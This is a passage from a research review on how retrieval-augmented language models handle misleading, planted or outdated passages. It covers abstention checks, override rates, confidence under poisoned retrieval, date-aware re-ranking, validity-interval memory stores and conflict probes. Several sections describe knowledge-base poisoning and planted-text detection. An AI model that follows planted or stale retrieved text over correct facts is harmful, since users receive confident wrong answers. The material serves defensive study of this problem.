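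- **Degraded:** Three slots hold supporting passages, and two hold passages that rank highly in the search but lack the answer.
- **Missing:** All five passages rank highly but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** One supporting passage has a wrong name, date or number in place of the answer, and the other four lack the answer.

The model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two. Setiawan took 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and could make a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000. He tested Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

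Setiawan compared five abstention policies. The baseline prompt does not mention abstaining. The explicit policy adds an instruction to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information, and the reasoned policy asks the model to analyse this step by step first. The other two policies also run the model without passages. The conflict check abstains if the two answers differ, and the inference check abstains if a passage contradicts the model's own answer.

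The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. "Correct answers lost" is the share of questions on which a policy abstained, out of those the model answered correctly with supportive passages under the explicit policy.

| Policy | Answers given, misleading | Answers given, supportive | Correct answers lost, supportive | Correct answers lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
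| Explicit | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) | 8.7% |
| Reasoned | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Inference check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Under the explicit policy, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers to misleading passages, 63% repeated the planted name or number and only 3% were correct. Setiawan concludes that such prompts make a model check whether the passages contain enough information, not whether the information is correct. A false passage can pass this check, which is the same as Joren and colleagues' sufficiency test.

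The prompts explain part of this result. Under the first three policies, they instruct the model to answer using only the supplied context, so a model that repeats the planted name is following instructions. The models also had little knowledge to check the passages against, since they answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly without passages. GRAB-RAG therefore mostly tests whether a model accepts a false answer to a question it can't answer itself, and much less whether it abandons a correct answer it already knows.

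The rate also varied with the dataset. Under the explicit policy, Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading Natural Questions items but 27.9% of those from HotpotQA, and the other two models also answered more often on Natural Questions. Setiawan suspects that a swapped name often breaks the chain of facts in a multi-hop question, so the model reacts to an inconsistency in the text. Some swaps were also easy to spot. Setiawan judged 13% of a sample of 200 to be broken, including one passage that described a conflict between Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery. With the broken swaps excluded, the models' answer rate was slightly higher.

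### Why both two-pass checks fail

The conflict check uses the model's memory as the standard. It first runs the explicit policy and abstains if that policy abstains. Otherwise, if the model gave an answer from memory with a stated confidence of at least 50 out of 100, the check compares that answer with the policy's answer and abstains if the two share too few words.

Abstaining when a passage contradicted the model's answer from memory reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers when all the passages were supportive. The answers from memory were usually wrong, yet the models reported an average confidence of about 91 in them, so the cutoff of 50 removed almost none of these answers. The system therefore abstained when a correct passage contradicted a confident wrong answer, and it would make the same error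 when a passage correctly updated what the model remembered.

Differences in wording explain only a small part of the loss. The standard setting requires an overlap score of 0.8 between the answers. When Setiawan lowered this to 0.2, the check still discarded 40.4% of the correct answers. The check also does nothing when the model has no answer from memory. When given no passages, Phi abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions, so the check reduced its answers to misleading questions only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

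The inference check replaces the word comparison with a natural language inference model, which labels each passage as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the answer from memory. The system abstains if any passage contradicts that answer. This check lost 31.0% of correct answers, fewer than the conflict check, but it still abstains when a correct passage contradicts a wrong memory. It also fails when the model's memory and the false passage contain the same wrong answer, because they don't contradict each other. Setiawan gives this as the reason why Llama answered few misleading Natural Questions items under this check and got none of them right. Neutral labels may also have contributed, since the system accepts the answer whenever no passage is labelled as contradicting it.

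Using Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan then had the inference check compare passages with the correct answer instead of the model's own. The share of correct answers lost with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered fell only from 7.4% to 6.9%. The comparison therefore mostly worked for clear passages, and most of the loss came from relying on the model's own unreliable answers. With degraded passages, the system still lost 58.3% of the correct answers, perhaps because the inference model classifies related passages that lack the answer as contradictions.

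### How often false text overrides a correct memory

Testing whether retrieved passages make a model abandon correct answers requires questions it can answer without them. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* defines the parametric override rate as the share of questions answered correctly without retrieval that the model gets wrong after reading the passages. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with three passages each. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49.

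| Passages | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models lost about two-fifths of their correct answers even with clean passages, so false text accounts for only part of the alarming rates in the last row. It added 19 percentage points for GPT-4o (14 questions) and 15 for LLaMA (7 questions). The "clean" passages came from an automatic Wikipedia search, and nobody checked whether they were useful, so many may not have contained the answer.

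Other tests found larger effects. Jin and colleagues report that one model answered 92.8% of CounterFact questions correctly without passages but only 36.0% with misleading ones. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) inserted common misconceptions into the context for TruthfulQA questions, and standard RAG answered only 15.0% correctly. They describe this as a worst case, not a sample of what a search engine would return.

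The main test used 2,250 questions with passages that a language model had altered. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly with these passages and 44.7% with none, so even the altered text helped on balance. A prompt that told the model to override the context when it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%. A five-step prompt raised it to 78.1%. In those steps, the model states the passage's answer and its own, isolates the claim on which they differ, and then decides. This prompt helped most with swapped names, where accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0%, and made no clear difference with shifted dates (68.8% to 71.3%).

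Such prompts are useful against invented errors, but a model told to reject whatever contradicts established facts would also reject the news of *Loper Bright* if its training ended before the ruling. Chen and colleagues tested the original passages as well as the altered ones, but the originals were not updates to facts the model had once learned correctly. The tests therefore can't show how many updates a model would reject when given these prompts.

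The same caution applies to training results. Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuning method called TRACE to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on ConFiQA's false passages from 8–13% to 37–48%. A Llama model trained the same way scored 85–92% with correct passages. A model can improve on both kinds of passage by keeping the facts it knows well and otherwise following the text, but this approach fails when one of those facts changes.

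### Confidence after reading false text

A gate might still catch false passages if they made the model less certain. *Evaluating RAG Reliability* scored the wording of each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). With three false passages, wrong answers were more assertive than wrong answers given after clean text, by an average of 1.61 points for GPT-4o and 1.59 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. This difference is called confidence inflation.

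These differences are so large, on a scale that ends at 2, that the wrong answers after clean passages must have averaged about 0.4 or less, which means most of them were hedged. Many may have been statements that the passages didn't settle the question, which the scoring would count as wrong. The measure may therefore partly compare confident errors with refusals.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, replaced two of five passages with planted text and sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B. These answers had higher average token probabilities and varied less across samples than answers from clean passages. A check for agreement among repeated answers would therefore tend to miss the planted text.

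Stated confidence does not always rise. *NOVA* (2026) found that models reading contradictory passages tend to settle on one answer with about the same confidence as when they read only a correct passage. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that confidence fell. The model gave its highest confidence rating to 95% of its answers from a clean index and 75% of those from a poisoned one. But the top rating was much less reliable after poisoning, when 61.6% of the answers that received it were correct, compared with 91.4% before. Across all ratings, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.489, no better than guessing.

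A separate inference model that verified the answers did even worse when no filter had removed the planted text. Its confidence was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.21), because the planted text supported the wrong answers and checking an answer against retrieved text can't reveal that the text is false.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that correct evidence improved both accuracy and calibration in six open-weight models answering biomedical questions, while incorrect evidence sharply reduced both. Changing the order of a correct and a contradictory document also changed the models' answers and confidence. A score that accounted for the conflict selected safer answers than confidence alone did. A system can use such a score to decide when to abstain, but the score doesn't identify which document is right.

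Ren and colleagues detected poisoned inputs more successfully using attention than using confidence. Their classifier looks for answers that draw mostly on a few passages, and it separated poisoned from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93. But the clean inputs were ordinary search results, with no true updates that contradicted the other passages, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier avoids the AV Filter's problem with lone correct passages.

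### Letting the operator state the assumption

If a gate can't work out how often passages are right, the operator can supply an estimate. Pham Van and Tran built a system that takes this number, *π*, as a setting. Before the model answers, it writes down what it knows about the question and the supplied facts, once normally and five more times with random sampling. A small trained network estimates how reliable each of these notes is. Another classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability *P* of being correct. The developers trained it on data in which a quarter of the contexts were right, so for other collections the system adjusts the probability of any answer that comes from the context:

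logit *P*′ = logit *P* + logit *π* − logit 0.25

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the classifier gives the passage's answer a probability of 0.5. If the operator believes that 75% of contexts are right, the formula raises this to 0.9; if only 10%, it lowers it to 0.25. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 0.5 and otherwise abstains, so whether it gives the passage's answer can depend on how reliable the operator believes the collection is.

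Pham Van and Tran score each method by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. On GRACE, with *π* at 0.25, their system scored 45.3 with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best rival scored 29.4 with Qwen and 27.5 with Llama. They also mixed correct and false contexts in different proportions and set *π* to match each mixture. No rival did significantly better at any mixture. Their system's advantage disappeared when nearly all the contexts were correct, because always following the context was then close to ideal.

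The results on outside data were less consistent. In ClashEval, 89% of the documents were altered. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, better than several methods that use both sources but worse than a method that ignored the documents and often abstained, which scored −9.5. The system's probabilities were also much too high, averaging 0.49 for answers that were right 18% of the time.

On 1,000 questions about housing law, the Qwen model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0, while a plain prompt that supplied both sources scored 11.4. Raising *π* to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8. Updates create the same difficulty, because the passage is right and the model's notes are wrong. An operator who knows this can set *π* close to 1, but the system then does little more than follow the passage.

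The operator also has to estimate *π*, for example by checking a sample of passages by hand. If 70 of 100 are correct, the true share is probably between about 60% and 79%. That estimate may not hold for every subject in the collection, and it goes out of date when a major ruling leads to many true corrections or an attacker adds many false ones.

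## Can a gate tell when a true passage has expired?

A 2015 textbook page that presents *Chevron* as current law is wrong only because it predates the 2024 ruling, so it would pass most of the checks described so far. Nobody tampered with it, a reputable publisher issued it, and it answers the question directly. Other pages from the same period agree with it, so a vote among passages may favour it.

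Good sources and agreement therefore don't protect against stale text. But stale text is in one respect easier to detect than a false passage, which a gate may be unable to distinguish from a correct update. A change in law or medical guidance usually has a recorded date, and a gate that has this date only needs to compare it with the date the question is about.

### Stale-document poisoning

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often outdated text makes a model abandon a correct answer. They call this stale-document poisoning, although it needs no attacker. Their benchmark contains 317 reversals that they verified against dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which doctors used to give routinely after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumped well. Later guidance withdrew or narrowed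 that advice.

Each item has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a short text in support of each answer. The main measure is

*P*<sub>m</sub> = (1/|*E*<sub>m</sub>|) · Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**[*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>i</sub>\*]

*E*<sub>m</sub> is the set of questions that model *m* answers correctly without retrieval, and the sum runs over that set. *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's answer after it reads the outdated text, *y*<sub>i</sub>\* is the current answer, and **1**[…] is 1 if these two answers differ and 0 otherwise. *P*<sub>m</sub> is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the model reads the outdated text.

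The best-known figures come from two small models answering the medical questions. When the prompt gave only the year and the outdated advice, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its 53 correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of its 51. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the loss to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Describing the text as the "most current" documentation, without that instruction, raised Qwen's loss to 61% but made no clear difference to Llama's.

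The next table gives the rates in all four fields, with both the instruction and the "most current" label.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without retrieval, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%) when given one outdated text. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt produced that result. It may have been the one with the instruction, as in the table, so the 89% should not be compared with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt. In the other fields, GPT-5.5 lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of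 15 in platform policy.

When the researchers supplied the current medical text instead, the models kept all their correct answers and corrected 97–100% of their wrong ones. This rules out the explanation that adding any document confuses the models. But the prompt again told them to follow the document, and a model that copied whatever it read would score 100% on this test, yet replace all its correct answers with wrong ones when given outdated text.

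The texts were also single sentences built from a template, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015" followed by the advice. A full guideline would contain more signs of its age, and a real search would usually return several documents. But ignoring retrieved text would not be a good defence, because without retrieval the twelve models in the main comparison answered 88–100% of long-settled medical reversals correctly, but only 61–90% of recent ones.

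### Changing only the date

The current and outdated texts give different advice, so a model might prefer one for reasons unrelated to its age. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals with a known changeover date and showed the model the same old text twice. Only the evaluation date, the date the prompt treats as the present, changed. It fell before the changeover in one prompt and after it in the other. The model chose between the old and the new answer, and the second measure is

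*G*<sub>m</sub> = *R*<sub>m</sub>(1) − *R*<sub>m</sub>(0)

*R*<sub>m</sub>(1) is how often the model gives the old answer while the text is still valid, and *R*<sub>m</sub>(0) is how often it does so after the text has expired. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0, whichever answer it prefers.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
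|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only the dates, the two large models switched correctly on 6 and 7 of the 50 items. Once the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, they switched on nearly all of them. The dates-only test (first column) is harder because the model has to know for itself when the advice changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the models never learned this or knew it and failed to use that knowledge.

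The researchers then looked for the cause inside the two large models, using up to 20 items per model where the expected switch occurred. They copied the hidden states at the evaluation date from the "still valid" prompt into the "expired" one. This shifted the preference towards the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. A shift of 7.8 logits multiplies the odds by about 2,500. Copying the states at the text's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

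Those large numbers are mostly a check that the method works, because the researchers copied the states at the first layer, which is much like retyping the date. Changing the date itself had nearly the same effect. Tracing the signal through later layers was more informative. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, first carried it to the point where the model answers. The same heads helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number passed a threshold. At layer 39 of Llama, they accounted for 39% of the effect in the expiry task, 36% in date comparison and 35% in the number task. The models therefore seem to use a general mechanism to compare dates, which can't help unless someone supplies the end date.

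A gate could also ask the model whether a text is current, superseded or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on the medical texts, giving the model both the source date and the evaluation date. Qwen2.5-7B gave the label "current" to 86 of 87 current texts and 10 of 87 outdated ones. A gate that accepted only texts with that label would have a miss rate of 11% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Llama-3.1-8B caught every outdated text but labelled 39 of the 87 current ones "superseded", a false-positive rate of 45%. Qwen's result is encouraging, but the test included no old texts that still applied, so the model may have judged by age alone.

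Labelling a text as doubtful did not stop the models from using it. When a separate prompt told them to follow the document, Qwen failed on 36 of 49 questions whose texts it had labelled "uncertain", and Llama failed on 35 of 53 whose texts it had labelled "superseded". A system that relies on such labels would have to remove the doubtful text.

### The Memory Trust Gap

Agents that work for the same person over many sessions often keep notes, which go out of date. These notes enter the prompt as text, so they pose the same problem as retrieved passages. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to find which features of a stale note make a model trust it.

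In one set of 150 scenarios, the note was the only evidence. The models followed a stale note 92–100% of the time, but nothing in the prompt revealed that it was stale. The other 150 scenarios also supplied the current value. For example, a calendar entry might place a meeting in Room B while an old note placed it in Room A. In this set, the smallest model followed a plain stale note 19% of the time, and the other models ignored it.

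Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features in all 16 combinations. The table shows how many percentage points each change raised or lowered the rate of following the stale note, averaged over the settings of the other three features.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label marking it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
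| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Put it before the current entry | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

Wrongly dating the note later than the current entry misled the larger models most, perhaps because they read dates more accurately. The rate of following the note jumped with a gap of just one day, and larger gaps added little. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also reacted strongly to dates. Putting the note first made none of the Llama models tested more likely to follow it, so the reversal in the last row may be specific to Qwen.

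These models reacted sharply to a difference of one day, while the models in the single-text experiment hardly reacted to dates. This may be because a model given two dated texts can pick the later one, whereas a model given only one needs information about whether anything changed after the text appeared.

Adding the source and date to each item raised accuracy from 37–49% to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. Removing the stale note raised accuracy to 95–100% for all four. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. The problem extends beyond notes, since the three smaller models relied more on the same wrong item when the prompt presented it as a document.

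### Ranking newer text higher

A retriever can use dates before the model sees any text. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that scores each document *d* for a question *q* as

*s* = 0.5 · cos(*d*, *q*) + 0.5 · *r*(*d*) + 0.1 · *I*<sub>sup</sub>(*d*)

The first term measures similarity to the question. *r*(*d*) is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest document in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. *I*<sub>sup</sub> is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance.

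Suppose a collection runs from 1984 to 2024. The 2015 textbook page has a similarity of 0.80, and a 2024 report that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* has a similarity of 0.70. Similarity alone puts the textbook first. With the re-ranker, the textbook scores 0.40 + 0.39 = 0.79 and the report scores 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.95. If the two dates were swapped in the metadata, the textbook would rank first, with 0.90 to the report's 0.84.

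The researchers ran the re-ranker on one current and two outdated documents per question. With correct dates, it reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two fields:

| Field and model | Similarity only | Re-ranked, correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

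More than half of the answers were still wrong. These rates appear to cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the model couldn't answer unaided, so they are not directly comparable with *P*<sub>m</sub>. Without dates, the largest gain was 4 points and one result got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

Many benchmarks are too easy for such methods. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined two existing test sets, including *HoH* (2025), which has about 96,000 questions for measuring the harm from outdated text. Nearly all the misleading documents in the two sets were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by choosing the newest. The researchers built a test of 144 questions in which that shortcut often fails.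 Some misleading documents were newer but answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. Others were old pages with a new publication date, or contained invented claims.

GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly with only the right documents and 64.6% when outdated documents were added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when newer off-target documents were included, and to 34.0% with republished and invented documents whose web addresses were hidden. Adding a re-ranker that combined dates with relevance slightly lowered accuracy in all these conditions. In a separate check, swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing their text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

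Outdated documents alone caused a small loss of 6.3 points. Compared with the medical results, this suggests that outdated text is far less harmful when the current text is beside it, although the two experiments used different models and questions.

### Storing when a fact is true

A text's publication date doesn't show how long its content stays true, since a page from 1990 may still be correct when one from last month is not. Some systems therefore store a validity interval, the period in which a fact holds. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this "valid time" from "transaction time", when the database recorded the fact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four timestamps per record, for the start and end of each period. A system that stores both periods can distinguish a fact that expired from an error that someone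 later corrected.

The rule in *Chevron* has a validity interval of 1984 to 2024, so a gate can accept the record for a question about the law in 2010 and reject it for one about the law today. Deleting the record would remove the source for the 2010 answer. *PACMI* (2026) also keeps stale records as history.

*NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) describes such a gate for ordinary documents. A language model splits the text into single facts, and the system gives each fact a validity interval and a status of active, deprecated or contested. It takes the end date from the text or from the revision in which the statement disappeared. It can also end a fact's interval when at least two sources support a newer, incompatible fact. If it finds no end date, it leaves the interval open. The system ranks only active facts whose intervals cover the date of the question.

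On TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change, the filter raised the share of retrieved relevant facts that were valid at the time of the question from 84.0% to 93.1%. The share of answers with inconsistent facts fell from 16.1% to 7.2%. Zerhoudi and colleagues report "no recall loss", but the share of relevant facts retrieved fell from 49.7% to 34.3%, and the F1 score of the answers fell from 0.165 to 0.125. With filtering by publication date, 92.1% of the retrieved relevant facts were valid, but the system retrieved only 0.2% of the relevant facts.

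The system is weakest at finding end dates. It detected only 66.7% of them, though 95.5% of those it found were accurate. When it misses an end date, it keeps treating the expired fact as current indefinitely. The two-source rule also delays the system's acceptance of real changes. If only one source had reported *Loper Bright*, the published algorithm would mark both the old and the new rule as contested, and the stricter version of the system would retrieve neither.

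Version records avoid much of this guesswork when documents come in numbered editions. *VersionRAG* (2025) links each document to its earlier versions and stores the changes between them as facts. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and on software documents it beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 points.

For facts without numbered editions, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) proposes that a new statement replace a stored one when both have the same subject and relation but different values. "The service runs on port 8080" would replace "The service runs on port 8000". Text similarity can't identify these replacements, because changing one number leaves a sentence almost identical. In Yadav's data, contradictions were slightly more similar to the original than rewordings were (0.81 against 0.80).

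When a 7-billion-parameter model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15–40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0–3% with the replacement rule. But Yadav develops the system, and each test had only 20 to 30 templated cases, in which the newer statement always arrived second and was always right. In a live collection, the rule would retire a true statement if a false one arrived later or if the system indexed an old page late.

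Even a correct validity interval can have little influence if the scoring is poor. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) combines similarity, date, confidence and links between records, and reports a fall in stale answers from 35.0% to 13.3% on a small synthetic test. Its formula gives an expired record a date score of 0.05 and a valid one 2<sup>−age/30</sup>, with age in days. A valid record therefore gets a lower date score than an expired one once it is about 130 days old, which might suit news but is wrong for law.

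### The cost of wrong validity records

A person or program has to fill in these records, and many facts change without an explicit correction. For example, a user who mentions a new commute in Austin implies that a stored Boston address is out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such changes, and Hu and Ramachandran report that the best score on it is 55.2%.

Systems can also mark facts as expired too soon. *MoM* (2026) tested cases in which two reports placed the same object in different locations, with no sign of which was newer. Graphiti, an existing memory system, kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases. After a later check settled which report was right, Graphiti's accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 97.9% for a method that kept both reports until the check.

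Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured how accurate validity labels must be before a system should act on them. Vinayaka started with correct labels on synthetic notes, then replaced a growing share of the labels at random. The table shows the change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with supplying every note without labels.

| Correct labels | Drop notes labelled outdated | Keep all notes, with labels |
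|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Keeping every note was no safer, because wrong labels still led the model to wrong answers. The benefit of dropping notes also depended on the kind of labeling error. When Vinayaka corrupted labels at a rate of 20% in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, dropping notes still gained 18.0 points if the errors only kept stale notes, but 4.7 points if they only removed current ones.

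This affects where an operator should set the threshold. If wrongly rejecting a current fact is twice as bad as accepting a stale one, the gate should reject a fact only if it is at least 67% likely to be outdated, since the threshold rule gives 1/(1 + 0.5). In medicine, accepting a stale fact could be the worse error, because acting on withdrawn advice may harm a patient. Vinayaka's prompt also forbade the model to use outside knowledge, so without the current note it usually could not answer correctly. Wrong rejections might do less harm in a RAG system that lets the model answer from memory.

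Vinayaka also tested a gate that decides whether to filter at all. For each level of label error, the gate tried filtering and not filtering on 102 questions with known answers, then used the better policy on another 102. Across all levels, accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always filtering, 56.9% for never filtering and 66.2% for the best choice in hindsight. The gate needs known answers from the same setting, and an operator would have to collect new ones whenever label quality changed.

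## Do gates trained on few constructed examples carry over to other data?

If a gate trained once also worked on other data, operators would not have to collect known answers for each new setting. The Grft paper reports that its module, trained on 200 questions from one dataset, transfers well to others.

They reason that the model already represents conflict. If its hidden states for false passages are separate from those for true ones, the gate only has to find the boundary, and a few hundred examples may be enough. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) makes a stronger version of the same argument, that a flat boundary separates conflicting from consistent statements in the hidden states.

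On the other hand, the boundary a gate learns may reflect how the examples were constructed. Swapping one name for another leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so a gate could learn to notice a name that does not fit its sentence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* criticizes such contradictions as shallow. If a chatbot wrote the false passages but not the true ones, a gate could learn to recognise the chatbot's style. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models use real retrieved text differently from synthetic text, and argues that generated passages inevitably have properties that distort studies of how models use context.

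How a contradictory passage is constructed also affects whether the model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. In one, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name. In the other, models followed the passage 96% of the time when the contradiction was written as fluent text.

Only new data can show what a gate has learned, because a gate can fit its training data well without learning anything that carries over. Each hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a flat boundary can almost always separate 400 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

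### Grft on COUNTERFACT and Natural Questions

Zeng and colleagues tested Grft on two datasets they had not used to train it. From COUNTERFACT, a collection of simple facts paired with false versions, they took 1,000 items that Llama-2-7B-Chat could answer and supplied either a contradictory or a correct passage. From Natural Questions, they took 1,200 questions the model could answer and added either a random passage or a related one without the answer.

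| Method | COUNTERFACT, contradictory | COUNTERFACT, correct | Natural Questions, related | Natural Questions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.24% | 93.56% | 52.47% | 38.84% |
| LoRA | 37.47% | 90.45% | 36.29% | 45.32% |
| Astute RAG | 51.43% | 87.94% | 60.39% | 68.74% |
| Grft | 62.52% | 95.11% | 62.18% | 62.95% |
| Grft with re-query | 75.78% | 97.61% | 83.13% | 82.20% |

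On other data, Grft gained 20 points on contradictions, compared with 26 on the short contradictions from its own dataset, which is respectable transfer for such a small module. On unhelpful passages, accuracy after re-querying fell from about 98% to about 83%. Some of that drop may come from questions the model answers less reliably from memory.

A bigger problem is that the model could answer every one of these questions unaided. A gate that flagged every passage as bad would make the system answer from memory and still score well in all four columns, so the results for correct passages can't be used to detect false alarms. False alarms cause wrong answers when the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, and neither of the new test sets includes such questions.

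The new passages are also constructed. COUNTERFACT replaces one part of a simple fact, so its false statements have the same form as the training sentence in which Sacramento is the capital of Harding County. The random passages in the Natural Questions test belong to other questions, and a gate might detect them because they share few words with the question being asked.

Success on COUNTERFACT is weak evidence that a method will work on real text. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven other ways of changing how models use context, across 11 models. Three of them brought every model that wasn't already perfect to a nearly perfect score at following COUNTERFACT's false statements. The same methods gave no comparable improvement on Natural Questions or on DRUID, which pairs real claims with evidence from the internet. Averaged over all types of passage, their net gains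 on those two sets were close to zero. Hagström and colleagues rewarded models for following a contradictory passage, while Zeng and colleagues rewarded them for resisting it, so these results don't predict how Grft would do on DRUID.

### A conflict probe trained on edited facts

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains a separate probe to detect conflicts, as part of a system called ProbeRAG. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. The frozen model reads each remaining statement, and the probe classifies the resulting hidden state as consistent or in conflict with the model's knowledge. ProbeRAG then marks the conflicting statements and gives them to a version of the model fine-tuned to attend more to them. Unlike Grft, which uses its gate to make the model object to contradictory text, ProbeRAG uses its probe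 to make the model follow it.

The training pairs come from MQuAKE, a dataset for knowledge editing (changing individual facts that a model has stored). Each pair has an original fact, labelled consistent, and its edited version, labelled conflicting. A probe that only detected unlikely statements would therefore also do well.

The researchers tested the probes on held-out MQuAKE facts and on three datasets for retrieval.

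| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

The probes' error rate rose from 2–3% to 11–20% on the new datasets, which the paper describes as good generalisation because they stayed far above chance. When conflicts are rare, however, most of the statements flagged at these error rates could be false alarms. If 5 of 100 retrieved statements conflict with the model's memory, and a probe is right 87% of the time on both conflicting and non-conflicting statements, it would catch about four of the five conflicts and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95 statements. The new datasets also contain artificial conflicts, including counterfactual passages in ConFiQA, so accuracy could drop further on real ones.

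A second experiment trained probes on different amounts of data. The probe trained on 200 examples was right 56.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those trained on 1,000 and 5,000 reached 86.7% and 87.4%. The result at 200 seems to contradict the claim that a few hundred examples suffice, but the probes also differed in size, with two, three and five layers, which may explain some of the gap. The weakest probe still raised the F1 score of the final answers by 4.0 points, whereas a random one lowered it by 1.4. A probe that close to chance should hardly help, so some of the gain may have come from elsewhere in the system.

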